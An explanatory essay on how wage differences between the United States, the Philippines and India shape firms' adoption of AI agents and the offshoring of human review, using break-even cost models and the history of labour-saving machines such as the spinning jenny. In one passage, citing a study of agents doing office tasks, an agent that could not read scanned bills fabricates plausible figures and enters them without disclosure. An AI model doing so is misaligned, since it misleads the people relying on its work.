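# How wage differences between countries affect the adoption and oversight of AI agents

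## Two opposite predictions about cheap skilled labour

For decades, companies in rich countries have sent office work to places where educated staff earn less, especially India and the Philippines. AI agents now compete for much of that work. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task from a stated goal, with little human direction. Running one costs roughly the same in every country, but the worker it might replace earns many times more in some countries than in others. This wage gap could affect how quickly firms adopt agents and where the people who check them live.

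When a customer of an American online shop asks for a refund on boots that came in the wrong size, a person or an automated system has to find the order, read the returns policy, decide whether the customer qualifies, send the money and write a reply. This is ordinary work for customer service staff in retail, according to *Customer Service Representatives*, a page of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of occupations. The bureau expects employment in the job to fall 5 percent between 2025 and 2035 as automated systems take over simple requests. It also expects some companies to keep in-house staff for complex requests, such as refunding accounts.

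The shop can give the query to a worker in Ohio, to a worker in Manila who logs in to the same order system, or to an agent working alone. It can also have the agent search and draft while a person in Ohio or Manila reads the proposed refund and approves it, corrects it or takes over the case. That person does oversight work, which is paid human work checking, correcting, approving or rescuing what an AI system does, in training or in use.

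Sending the query to Manila is offshoring, which means moving work to another country, either within the same company or to a contractor. If the shop pays a contractor to run its customer support, it is also buying business process outsourcing (BPO), which means contracting out office functions such as support, payroll or claims handling. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *2020 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* counts help desks, call centres, procurement and order processing as BPO. BPO can also stay within one country, as when a contractor in Ohio answers an Ohio shop's messages. When it crosses a border, the usual motive is labour arbitrage, which means profiting from a wage gap by having work done where it costs less.

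### What the same job pays in three countries

Factor prices are the prices that firms pay for labour, machines and computing. For the refund query, the relevant ones are the agent's running cost and the worker's pay, and only pay differs between countries.

In the United States, the median customer service representative earned $21.53 an hour in May 2025, or $44,770 a year, according to official figures. Business support firms, the American counterparts of a Manila contractor, paid $17.68 an hour.

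The Philippine and Indian numbers are rougher because they come mostly from salary websites, which are weaker evidence than government surveys. Payscale's *Average Call Center Agent Salary in Philippines* gives an average of ₱240,000 for 2026, or ₱20,000 a month. This is believable, since full-time workers of all kinds averaged ₱21,544 a month in the 2024 official survey covered by BusinessWorld's *PHL monthly full-time wage averages P21,544* (2025). Entry-level outsourcing staff earn less, about ₱15,000 a month according to a workers' group cited by the Philippine site radar.ph. For India, Payscale's *Average Call Center and Customer Service Executive Salary in India* gives an average of about ₹202,000, while its *Average Call Center Representative with Customer Service Skills Salary in India* gives about ₹293,000 for what sounds like the same job. Paylab's *Salary for position Call Operator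 in India* puts 80 percent of operators between €2,196 and €6,072 a year, which would place the lower Payscale average among the worst-paid tenth. The Indian figures are therefore best read as a range.

The table converts these into dollars at market exchange rates. It uses 61.6 pesos to the dollar, the rate implied by the conversions in Sasha Rogelberg's August 2026 Fortune article, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. For India, it assumes a round 90 rupees to the dollar.

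| Job | Pay as reported | Dollars a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, United States (median) | $21.53 an hour | 44,770 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Customer service at US business support firms (median) | $17.68 an hour | about 36,800 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Call-centre agent, Philippines (average) | ₱240,000 a year | about 3,900 | Payscale |
| Entry-level outsourcing worker, Philippines | ₱15,000 a month | about 2,900 | radar.ph |
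| Customer service executive, India (average) | ₹201,959 a year | about 2,200 | Payscale |
| Call-centre representative, India (average) | ₹292,774 a year | about 3,300 | Payscale |

On these numbers, the American median is more than eleven times the Philippine average and between 14 and 20 times the Indian one. The gap narrows for experienced staff. Rogelberg gives a range of $243 to $1,948 a month for Filipino call-centre workers, against an American average of about $2,866, so the best paid earn about two thirds of that average.

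The pay gap is similar in software. Applications programmers in Philippine telecommunications and information systems averaged ₱73,804 a month in 2024, according to PhilSTAR Life's *Here are the highest-paying jobs in the PH* (2025), which drew on the same official survey. At the 2026 exchange rate that is about $14,400 a year. An American customer service representative at the bottom tenth of the pay scale makes more than twice as much.

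The loaded wage is a worker's full hourly cost to the employer, including benefits, management and premises. For offshore work these extras are large. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *2021 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* (2023) allows a rough estimate. In 2021, Philippine firms in customer relationship management, which includes call centres, had 465,248 workers, spent ₱319 billion and took in ₱376 billion. That is about ₱687,000 of cost and ₱809,000 of revenue per worker, or roughly $11,100 and $13,100 at the 2026 exchange rate. Revenue per worker is the better guide to what a client pays for a year of one person's work. The ratio of the American median wage to that revenue is a little over three to one, compared with eleven to one for wages alone. The true ratio is higher, because the American figure excludes benefits, management and premises, but it is still well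 below eleven to one.

These dollar figures don't show how well the workers live, because prices are lower in Manila than in Ohio. If 20 pesos bought in Manila what a dollar buys in Ohio, a salary of ₱240,000 would buy as much as $12,000 does in Ohio, about three times what the market exchange rate implies. Purchasing-power comparisons like this are the right way to judge whether a job is decently paid. The workers' group quoted by radar.ph was making that sort of argument when it petitioned for a living wage of ₱1,200 a day, against a Metro Manila minimum of ₱695. But an employer choosing between Ohio and Manila compares wages at the market rate, because it pays in dollars and buys pesos at that rate. Even the wage in the petition then comes to about $19.50 a day, less than the median American representative earns in an hour.

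### Little to save, so little adoption

The first prediction is that cheap labour slows the adoption of agents, because firms adopt them to save on wages and save little where wages are low.

If the refund query takes ten minutes, it costs $3.59 in pay at the American median and about 89 cents in Manila, at the loaded cost estimated above. Suppose an agent that works equally well in both places costs 50 cents per query, and a person must spend five minutes checking its work (both numbers are invented for illustration). With an Ohio employee checking, the total is about $2.29 and the employer saves $1.30. With a Manila employee checking, the total is about 95 cents, so a Philippine retailer that switched to the agent would lose money.

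Lower agent prices weaken the prediction. If checking took two minutes instead of five, the Manila total would fall to about 68 cents and switching would save money there too, but only 21 cents a query, compared with $2.37 in Ohio. A firm also has to connect the agent to its order system and test it, and a smaller saving takes longer to cover that expense. So if prices fell somewhat, the prediction could still hold in a weaker form, with low-wage firms adopting agents later rather than not at all.

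AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that AI systems able to stand in for remote workers would probably cost much less than people in developing countries, since running them costs almost nothing beyond the fees for using the model. If that is right, the difference between $3.59 and 89 cents stops mattering much, because the agent would cost less than either. The commentary also predicts that value will move from contractors in poor countries to AI systems run by corporations in rich ones. Its argument depends on the agent needing hardly any human help, since a few minutes of human checking per query can cost more than the computing.

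### Cheap checkers, so more adoption elsewhere

The opposite prediction is that cheap labour in the Philippines would speed up adoption in the United States, because American firms could have the agent's work checked there. A reviewer needs a screen, a login and enough knowledge of the returns policy to spot a bad refund, and can have all of these in Manila. Five minutes of checking costs about $1.79 in Ohio and 45 cents in Manila, so moving it would cut the shop's total in the example from $2.29 to 95 cents. If American firms put the checking where it is cheapest, oversight work would move to low-wage countries, and the agent would become worth using for American tasks that would not have justified an American reviewer.

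In *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan lists supervising automated processes among the more specialised services that Philippine firms could sell, along with financial analysis and healthcare administration. Punongbayan warns that such work requires domain knowledge, sound judgment and safeguards for clients' information.

However, a shop that can send the checking to Manila can usually send the whole query there too. In the example, a Manila worker with no agent costs 89 cents, slightly less than the agent and its Manila checker together. Offshore checking therefore speeds up adoption only if the agent is good and cheap enough to beat the Manila worker as well, or if the shop has a reason not to send the whole job abroad that doesn't apply to the checking. Customers' dislike of talking to foreign call centres might be such a reason,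 since they never speak to the reviewer.

Law could have the opposite effect. The FCC's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026), a proposed rule from the US communications regulator, would limit the use of foreign call centres, and the regulator also asked for comment on covering emails, texts and online chats. One of its stated aims is to protect consumers' sensitive information. A reviewer in Manila who opens a customer's order sees that information, as a call-centre worker would. If the United States adopts rules of this kind and they cover reviewers, some oversight work will stay in the country at several times the price.

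### How both could be true

The two predictions are compatible because they concern different firms. The prediction of slow adoption is about a Philippine retailer with Philippine customers, which could employ a local clerk on local pay instead of using an agent. The prediction about checking is about an American retailer, which would have to pay an American clerk instead. Low pay in Manila makes the agent less attractive to the Philippine retailer and makes a reviewer in Manila more attractive to the American one. A Philippine city could therefore have few agents in its own shops and banks but thousands of people approving the decisions of agents that work for companies abroad.

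Contractors in Manila with American clients fall in between. Their customers are in a rich country, but an agent has to cost less than a Philippine wage to replace their staff. The American market supplied 64 percent of the Philippine industry's foreign revenue in 2021, according to the Philippine Statistics Authority. These contractors could put off adopting agents for the same reason as the local retailer, or their clients could adopt agents and hire the contractors to check the agents' work.

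Total employment is a poor way to choose between the predictions. Rogelberg reports the argument of Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, that job losses from AI ought to appear first in India and the Philippines, where unemployment has instead been falling. Rising call-centre employment would fit slow adoption, a growing trade in oversight, or Slok's own explanation that AI makes customer service cheaper, so companies buy more of it. Punongbayan points out that a firm can cut some jobs while adding others, and that hiring might have been stronger without automation.

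The prediction of slow adoption would gain support if firms serving local customers in India and the Philippines used agents less than American firms of the same size and industry, after allowing for differences in internet access, language and income. It would gain more support if pay predicted adoption within a single country. Programmers in the Philippines earn more than three times the average wage, for example, so firms there should hand programming to agents sooner than clerical work. The prediction would be in doubt if agents spread as fast through shops in Manila as through shops in Ohio.

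Contracts and job advertisements could test the prediction about checking by showing whether work reviewing and rescuing agents is growing faster in India and the Philippines than in rich countries, and whether foreign clients are paying for it. The claim about speed also needs evidence that American firms with offshore reviewers use agents for tasks that similar firms without such reviewers still give to people. The prediction would lose support if companies kept their reviewers at home despite the higher cost, or if agents came to need so little checking that moving it abroad saved almost nothing.

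## When an AI agent costs less than a worker

The refund example compared the cost of a clerk's time with an agent's fee plus five minutes of checking. It left out the costs of setting up the agent and of its mistakes, either of which can change which option is cheaper. With both included, the comparison depends on the break-even wage, the loaded wage above which an agent does a task more cheaply than a worker.

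### From two bills to one wage

If a task takes a worker h hours and the loaded wage is w dollars an hour, then:

worker's cost = w × h

Pay alone understates what a worker costs. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents on commercial tasks, prices American labour at 1.3 times the hourly wage to allow for healthcare, retirement contributions and paid leave. At that rate, an American customer service worker on the median wage of $21.53 costs about $28 an hour. Philippine call-centre firms spent about $11,100 per worker, or $5.34 an hour over a 2,080-hour year. The American worker therefore costs a little over five times as much, and probably somewhat more, since the multiplier leaves out management and premises.

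An agent's bill has three parts. The running cost, c, covers computing or licence fees for one task. The set-up cost, S, covers connecting the agent to the firm's systems, writing its instructions and testing it, and a firm that expects to run N tasks has to recover S/N on each. Then someone has to check the work. The review share, v, is the human time spent checking and fixing an agent's output, as a fraction of the time a person would need to do the task. If the reviewer's loaded wage is r, then:

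agent's cost = c + S/N + v × h × r

Setting up an AI agent can cost far more than the computing it uses. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), engineers ran an agent on a single small device that drew tens of watts. Electricity was their smallest cost and labour their largest, because someone had to write and calibrate a separate checking script for each new type of task before the agent produced its first usable result.

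Suppose the reviewer earns the same as the worker, so that r equals w. The agent is cheaper when c + S/N + v × h × w is less than w × h. Rearranging gives the break-even wage:

w∗ = (c + S/N) ÷ ((1 − v) × h)

The numerator is what the firm spends on the agent per task, and the denominator is the human time saved. An agent that costs $7 per task and saves 0.8 hours breaks even at a wage of $8.75 an hour. As v approaches 1, the break-even wage rises without limit. If checking the agent's work takes longer than doing the task, no wage is high enough to justify using the agent.

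Reviewers sometimes earn more than the worker. A clerk can check another clerk's refund, but a tax return may need a senior accountant, and paying a reviewer twice the worker's wage has the same effect as doubling the review share. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that if experts' wages rise faster than their checking speeds up, checking can become too expensive to do, which gives firms a reason to run agents without it. Reviewers' capacity also limits how much work a firm can hand over to agents. In the cost model in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), developers can supervise only a limited amount of output, and agents added beyond that point are underused.

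### The same agent in two countries

In this illustrative example, a task takes one hour. The loaded wage is $40 in the United States and $8 in India, roughly the five-to-one gap estimated above. The agent costs $3 per task to run and $4 per task to set up, wherever it is used. The review share is 0.2. An American firm that uses Indian labour pays 50 percent extra for coordination, bringing the cost to $12 an hour.

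| Who does the task | Labour | Agent | Total | Total if the agent costs $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firm, US worker | $40 | none | $40 | $40 |
| US firm, agent with US reviewer | $8 | $7 | $15 | $14 |
| US firm, Indian worker | $12 | none | $12 | $12 |
| US firm, agent with Indian reviewer | $2.40 | $7 | $9.40 | $8.40 |
| Indian firm, Indian worker | $8 | none | $8 | $8 |
| Indian firm, agent with Indian reviewer | $1.60 | $7 | $8.60 | $7.60 |

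If the American firm had to use American reviewers, the agent would cost $15, so the firm would send the job to an Indian worker for $12. If it can hire Indian reviewers, the agent costs $9.40 and the firm uses it instead. The Indian firm can use the same agent and reviewers without the coordination surcharge, but it keeps its workers because they cost $8 and the agent costs $8.60.

Offshore review changes the American firm's choice only when running and set-up costs together fall between $4 and $9.60. Below $4, an agent with an American reviewer is already cheaper than the Indian worker. Above $9.60, the Indian worker is cheaper than an agent, even one with an Indian reviewer. A firm that can't send the whole job abroad, perhaps because its customers object, would adopt the agent anyway, since it costs $15 a task with an American reviewer, far less than the American worker's $40. Offshore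 review would save that firm a further $5.60 a task.

A small change in one input can change the Indian firm's decision. If running and set-up costs fall from $7 to $6, its break-even wage falls from $8.75 to $7.50 and it switches to the agent, saving 40 cents a task. At the original $7, it would also switch if the review share fell below 0.125. The American firm that replaces an Indian worker with an agent and an Indian reviewer saves $3.60 a task when running and set-up costs are $6.

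### The hardest task worth automating

The example is about which firms would automate a single task. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) consider which of its many tasks a firm would automate. Their paper is mainly about why job losses from AI might show up before job creation, but its adoption rule also applies well to wage differences.

In their model a person needs one hour for each task. An agent needs computing, and tasks differ in how much. The symbol k stands for the computing a task requires, including retries, and γ (gamma) for how efficiently AI systems use computing, so the task consumes k/γ units. Each unit costs p. The agent also needs v hours of human review and expected correction for every acceptable result, at the ordinary wage w. Automating is worthwhile when:

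pk/γ + wv ≤ w

Solving for k gives the cutoff, the most computing-hungry task that is still worth automating:

k∗ = γ(1 − v)w / p

Better AI raises the cutoff, and more expensive computing or more review lowers it. If suppliers charge the same price for computing (p) worldwide, and AI quality (γ) and the review share (v) are also the same in every country, the cutoff is proportional to the wage (w). With a review share of 0.2, a firm will spend up to $32 on computing to save an hour's work when the wage is $40 an hour, and up to $6.40 when it is $8.

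How much less a low-wage country automates depends on how many tasks lie between the two cutoffs. Esposito and Zhang model a single economy, but their benchmark numbers can be extended to a second one. They spread k evenly between 0 and 2 and start with firms automating 20 percent of tasks, which puts the cutoff at 0.4. In a country with wages a fifth as high, the cutoff would be 0.08 and firms would automate 4 percent. If γ rises fivefold while wages and the price of computing stay the same, the high-wage country automates every task and the low-wage country automates 20 percent. If γ rises twenty-five-fold, both automate every task. The gap grows from 16 percentage points to 80 and then disappears, so a widening gap in AI use between rich and poor countries would not show that the gap will last. The exact figures depend on the even spread, which is a simplifying assumption, and in the full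 model wages and computing prices would change too.

Offshoring narrows the gap by lowering the American firm's limit. An American firm that can hire an Indian worker for $12 will spend no more than $9.60 on computing to replace that worker. That is only one and a half times the Indian firm's limit, and the difference comes entirely from the coordination surcharge. For work that can move abroad, cheap Indian labour therefore slows adoption in the United States as well as in India.

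The rule leaves out set-up costs. Esposito and Zhang assume that firms already have the infrastructure they need, and note that if integration had a fixed cost, future savings would have to be large enough to cover it.

### What agents and people have cost in practice

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares the costs most directly. It covers 16 office tasks, such as checking attendance data, matching invoices and designing a landing page. Three freelancers hired through Upwork, an online marketplace, worked on each task, as did several agents. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 a task. OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, or 96 percent less, and $2.39 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, or 90 percent less.

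It's unclear which country's wages the $24.79 reflects, because Wang and colleagues report neither the freelancers' countries nor their hourly pay, and Upwork's freelancers live all over the world. The agents' costs aren't for equivalent work either, since their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than people's. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills made up plausible numbers and put them in the spreadsheet without mentioning it. The models are more than a year old, though, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on tasks like these.

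Suppose half the agent's results fail and a person redoes them. The more expensive agent then costs $2.39 plus half of the freelancers' $24.79, or about $14.80 a task before the cost of checking, which still saves about $10. If the freelancers had charged a fifth as much, $4.96 a task, the agent and the repeated work would cost $4.87, and any serious checking would cost more than the nine cents saved.

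Checking AI's work can also be slow. Freelancers in the study who used AI for a single step of their work finished 24.3 percent faster than those who used none, while those who gave AI the whole task took 17.7 percent longer, partly because they spent time verifying and debugging. That slowdown means a review share above 1, but it is based on only about three workflows, since about a quarter of the 48 human workflows used AI and a quarter of those relied on it for everything. Wang and colleagues suggest that these freelancers may also have been less skilled.

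*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives a general way to add failures to the bill. The firm pays for the agent and for checking, and when a check catches an error the worker does the task again at full cost. If checks catch every error and q is the agent's success rate, the break-even wage becomes:

w∗ = (c + S/N) ÷ ((q − v) × h)

Here v covers only checking, because the formula counts repeated work separately. An agent whose success rate is below the review share can never pay for itself.

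Success rates vary widely even within one company. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs, 46 percent of all research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 25 percent of coding tasks for the software that serves its models. At those rates, the illustrative one-hour task, with $7 of machine cost and a fifth of an hour for checking, has break-even wages of about $12, $27 and $140 an hour. A firm paying $40 an hour would automate the first two kinds of work, while a firm paying $8 would automate none.

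Agents can also cost far more than a few dollars to run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day. The median daily figure would pay more than forty Philippine programmers on the average salary of about $58 a day. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and its researchers are among the most expensive workers anywhere, so few firms will resemble it. But the figure shows how much computing agents can use when nobody is trying to limit spending, as a software contractor in Manila would have to.

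*As AI Costs Rise, Value of "Labor Savings" Erodes* (Ammachchi, 2026) quotes Miki Furman, technology chief of the outsourcing firm Call Force Global, as saying that AI now costs more on some workflows than the labour it was meant to save. Furman's company sells human labour, which is a reason for caution. The article also quotes Bryan Catanzaro of the chipmaker Nvidia, who says that computing costs far more than the employees on Catanzaro's team, but that team does deep-learning research and its computing presumably includes much besides agents. Kuber Sharma of UiPath, which sells automation software, makes a more useful point. Sharma says that companies comparing the cost of AI with that of labour routinely omit the engineers who keep an agent working as models change and unusual cases accumulate. In the formula, that upkeep belongs in c or S.

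### Gartner's three-dollar forecast

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer service query it resolves, more than many offshore workers cost per query. It expects this because data centres are getting more expensive, AI vendors will stop subsidising prices to win customers, and companies will use AI for harder queries that consume more computing and need costly specialists. It also expects that rules guaranteeing access to a human will increase the number of queries people handle by 30 percent by 2028.

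If the forecast is right, $3 would pay for 34 minutes of work at the Philippine loaded cost of $5.34 an hour, so the agent would cost more than a Manila worker on any query the worker could settle in less time. For a ten-minute query, the break-even wage would be $18 an hour, or higher if the $3 does not include all the human checking. An American representative, at about $28 an hour, would still cost more than the agent.

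One objection in Clark's *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* is that the offshore figure often leaves out management, training, quality control and staff turnover. This is true of many quoted prices but doesn't change the comparison here, because the Philippine cost above includes all of a firm's spending and is still only 89 cents for a ten-minute query. Clark also points out that offshore staff often do structured work such as billing inquiries, while companies use generative AI for a wider range of conversations, so the two averages may cover different kinds of queries.

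A third, stronger objection is that an average of $3 could hide password resets that cost a few cents and disputes that cost $20, in which case a sensible firm would give the agent only the resets. Matt Nalley, of the outsourcing company Magellan Solutions, told Clark that simple, repeatable queries will almost always be cheaper for AI than for a person, even though his employer sells offshore labour and would gain from the opposite conclusion. Gartner's forecast is about full automation, and its announcement doesn't break down the $3, so it gives little indication of how many queries would be cheaper to automate.

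AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text. The cost of running an agent on a task is the price of a token multiplied by the number the agent uses. Tokens from a model of a given ability have become much cheaper since 2023, which is the usual reason people expect agents to undercut workers everywhere. But an agent that plans, searches, tests its work and retries uses many more tokens than a chatbot answering one question. If the price halves and the agent uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50 percent more.

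The evidence on use comes mainly from OpenAI. Its *How agents are transforming work* shows median token output among its researchers rising 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, doubling about every five weeks. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds a similar pace after valuing the tokens at the prices outside customers pay, so the bill at those prices grew despite any price cuts. Neither measure is a cost per task. Researchers may be running many more tasks instead of spending more on each, in which case the break-even wage has not risen.

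The same doubt applies to the claim that data centre costs will push prices up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes record spending on computing by AI companies, and Google alone reported more than $150 billion of capital investment in 2025. Companies could be spending this much because each query is getting more expensive, or because they expect to serve many more queries. Gartner may be right about 2030, but the evidence so far doesn't favour a rising cost per query over a falling one.

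### Why set-up, errors and small scale weigh more on low wages

A low-wage firm saves less on each task, so it needs more tasks to recover its set-up cost. Suppose the $4 of set-up per task in the example is $400,000 spread over 100,000 tasks. Before set-up, an American firm that replaces American workers and keeps American reviewers saves $29 a task, so it recovers the $400,000 after about 13,800 tasks. The Indian firm saves $3.40 a task and needs about 118,000. That is more than eight times as many, although the wage gap is only five to one, because both firms pay the same $3 running cost, which uses up a larger share of the Indian firm's saving on wages. A bank in Mumbai might have enough tasks, but a shop with a few thousand queries a year would not, and a similar shop in Ohio might not reach even the American threshold.

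Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, reach a related result for computer vision, software that interprets images. Using American wages and firm sizes, they estimate that firms building their own systems could profitably automate only about 11 percent of the wages they pay for tasks this software could do. The share rises sharply if one supplier builds the system and sells it to every firm with the same task, because those firms then share the development cost. A ready-made refund agent, priced per query, could therefore help a small Indian shop more than a large fall in token prices would, as long as the shop's orders and policies fit the standard product.

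Low wages can also reduce the set-up cost. If most of the $400,000 is engineers' pay, an Indian firm that hires local engineers may spend less than an American one. In the example, the Indian firm would switch if its set-up cost fell by just over 15 percent. The assumption that machines cost the same everywhere is more reliable for computing than for the work of installing them.

The cost of having a worker redo an agent's mistakes is proportional to the wage, but other losses from errors don't depend on wages. If the agent wrongly refunds a $100 pair of boots once more in every 200 tasks than a clerk would, the shop loses an average of 50 cents a task, in India as in the United States. This hardly matters to a firm paying a $40 wage. For the Indian firm that switched when the agent's cost fell to $6, it raises the break-even wage from $7.50 to about $8.13, which is more than the firm pays,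 so it goes back to its workers. A shop selling $20 sandals would lose less per wrong refund than one selling imported phones.

Firms can respond by choosing a different agent. Li and colleagues find that moving an AI system from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more than reaching good accuracy, and that it is often cheapest to stop short and let people do the rest. The cheapest stopping point depends on those people's wages. A cruder agent might cost $3.50 a task, including set-up, and need half an hour of human work for each one-hour task. With an American reviewer, the total is $23.50, compared with $15 for the better agent. At the Indian firm, the total is $7.50, which is less than both the better agent at $8.60 and the worker at $8. Low wages in this case lead the firm to buy a worse agent and employ more people to correct it, rather than go without an agent.

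## High wages and labour-saving machines: theory and history

A firm can use the break-even wage to decide whether to adopt a tool that already exists. Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether high wages speed up mechanisation across whole countries, and whether they lead people to invent better machines. Historians have tested the answers with evidence from spinning wheels, cotton plantations and car factories.

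### Expensive labour as a spur to invention

The British economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "a spur to invention", and that inventors look for ways to use less of whatever has become expensive. Economists call this induced innovation. In 1962 the historian H. J. Habakkuk used a similar argument to explain why the United States mechanised faster than Britain in the nineteenth century. American labour was scarcer and cost more, so an American manufacturer gained more by replacing a worker with a machine.

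Habakkuk's argument covers both choosing a machine and inventing one. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) shows why the difference matters. If every manufacturer can buy the same machines and picks the cheapest method, American firms may choose machines while British firms choose workers. The American firms are not more advanced in that case, because a British firm that copied them would produce less for its money. Scarce labour produces real advances only if it leads someone, such as an inventor who sells machines to a whole industry, to create a technology that other firms can also use.

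### Zeira's wage threshold

The economist Joseph Zeira built a model of the choice between workers and machines in *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998). New machines reduce the labour a task needs but require more capital, and only countries with high productivity adopt them. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, give the condition in its simplest form. A person can produce one unit of task j with one unit of labour, at wage w. A machine can produce the same unit using k(j) units of capital, and R is the cost of each unit of capital, including interest and wear. Firms use the machine only if:

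R × k(j) ≤ w

This resembles Esposito and Zhang's cutoff for agents, but without the human review. A machine that replaces one customer service worker at a full cost of $11,000 a year would be worth buying at the American median wage, but average pay in the Philippines would have to almost triple before it was worth buying there.

The gap between rich and poor countries then keeps widening. Workers in the remaining tasks have more capital to work with, so they produce and earn more, and their higher wages make the next machine worthwhile. A country whose wages start below the threshold for adoption does not get these gains. Zeira concludes that adoption greatly amplifies productivity differences that already existed for other reasons.

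The 1998 model also implies that workers' share of national income eventually falls to zero, which has not happened. Nakamura and Zeira correct this by adding a steady supply of new tasks that people do before machines can, without changing the adoption condition.

### When scarce labour slows invention

Zeira's model takes the machines as given. Acemoglu finds that whether scarce labour encourages people to develop better ones depends on how the technology affects the value of an extra worker.

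Acemoglu calls a technology strongly labour-saving if improving it reduces the marginal product of labour (the output added by one more worker), and strongly labour-complementary if improving it raises that product. If G is output, L is labour and θ (theta) is the level of technology, ∂²G/∂L∂θ is negative in the first case and positive in the second. Acemoglu proves that scarce labour encourages technological advances in the labour-saving case and discourages them in the labour-complementary case.

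Software that helps every clerk answer 10 percent more queries gives a company with 1,000 clerks the work of 100 more, but a company with 500 clerks the work of only 50 more. This software is less valuable when clerks are scarce, so its developers have less reason to improve it. Scarcity has the opposite effect on software that answers queries without a clerk, because each hour of a clerk's time that it frees for other work is worth more.

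In one of Acemoglu's examples, an inventor chooses how far a labour-saving technology shifts work from people to capital, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the market wage of 4 units, the inventor chooses 0.75. If the government imposes a minimum wage of 5, the inventor chooses 0.80, and employment falls by almost half. Total output can rise or fall, depending on other features of the economy.

The result contradicts the usual reading of Hicks and Habakkuk, because most standard models of economic growth treat technology as labour-complementary. In those models, high wages slow progress because fewer workers use each advance and less profit is left to pay for it. In models where machines take over workers' tasks, like Zeira's, technology tends to be labour-saving, but Acemoglu needs further assumptions to guarantee this. Scarce labour may also speed up technology in one industry and hold it back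 in another in the same country.

### The spinning jenny in England, France and India

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that Britain mechanised first because its wages were high and its coal was cheap. In his account, machines that used more capital and energy but less labour were therefore profitable in Britain before they were profitable elsewhere. His most detailed case, the spinning jenny, tests only the wage part of the argument, because women turned it by hand, without coal.

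James Hargreaves, an illiterate handloom weaver from Lancashire, developed the jenny in the 1760s. It spun many threads at once from a single wheel. A jenny with 24 spindles cost about 70 shillings, while a spinning wheel cost a shilling or less. In Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, the test is whether the labour a jenny saved was worth its price. The formula is:

J = Σ (w × ΔL − m) ÷ (1 + r)^t

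J is the price of the jenny, w the spinner's daily wage, ΔL the days of work saved each year and m the yearly cost of upkeep. The sum runs over each year t of the machine's life. Solving for r gives the annual return on buying a jenny, which the spinner can compare with the return on other uses of the money.

Allen assumes that a spinner worked the equivalent of 100 full days a year and that the jenny tripled her output per hour, saving her about 67 days of work a year. At the English wage of 6¼ pence a day, that was worth about 35 shillings. The jenny cost 70 shillings and upkeep took 7 shillings a year, so she gained 28 shillings a year, an annual return of 38 percent over ten years. A French spinner earned 9 sous a day and paid about 140 livres for a jenny. With 20 sous to the livre, she saved 30 livres a year and spent 14 on upkeep, for an annual return of 2.5 percent. Other investments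 at the time paid about 15 percent.

Some of these inputs are guesses. Allen takes the machine's lifespan and upkeep from a hand-operated spinning machine that planners promoted in India in the 1950s. The return in India, minus 5.2 percent, is conjecture, because Allen had to infer both the price of a jenny and women's wages. But the difference between England and France holds under other assumptions. Across nine combinations of working time and productivity, the English return ranged from 12 to 59 percent, and the French return reached 15 percent in only one.

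Actual use fits the calculation. Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies by 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, almost all in state-supported factories. The French knew about the machine. An official obtained one from Lancashire in 1771, had it copied and tried to popularise it. There is no record of anyone in India considering it.

Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, object to Allen's assumption that a spinner with a jenny would produce the same amount of yarn in less time. If she worked the same hours and spun more, they argue, the jenny would have been profitable in both England and France. Allen accepts that this is more realistic, but after reworking the calculation to include the extra work of preparing the cotton and winding the yarn, he still finds that the jenny was profitable in England and not in France.

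### Were English spinners well paid?

A more serious objection is that English spinners' wages may not have been high. *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, by Humphries and Schneider, uses evidence from merchants' accounts, workhouses, spinning schools and charity schemes. Contemporaries often said that a good spinner could make a pound of yarn a day, and Allen's later work assumes that she earned 8 pence for it. But in one merchant's accounts, spinners averaged about 3.4 pounds a week. Most spinners in the records earned 3 to 4 pence a day, and their pay did not rise in the decades before the jenny. Humphries and Schneider conclude that high wages can't have been the reason spinning was mechanised.

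Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, replies that most spinners worked part-time. At 40 percent of the full-time wage of 8 pence, they would earn 3.2 pence, so Allen's own model implies the low earnings. Allen adds that charities and workhouses chose people because they could not support themselves, so these people's output understates what an ordinary spinner could do. Allen also rejects the idea that low pay encouraged mechanisation, because women worked both the wheel and the jenny, and the less they earned, the less money the jenny saved.

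The two sides then argued about piece rates. In *Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider added 1,726 observations and pointed out that merchants paid by the pound, however long the work took. Rising costs would therefore have shown up in the price per pound, but Humphries and Schneider found no rise around 1760. They also noted that Allen had dropped an earlier figure of 12 pence a day, which had made wages appear to peak just as the spinning machines arrived.

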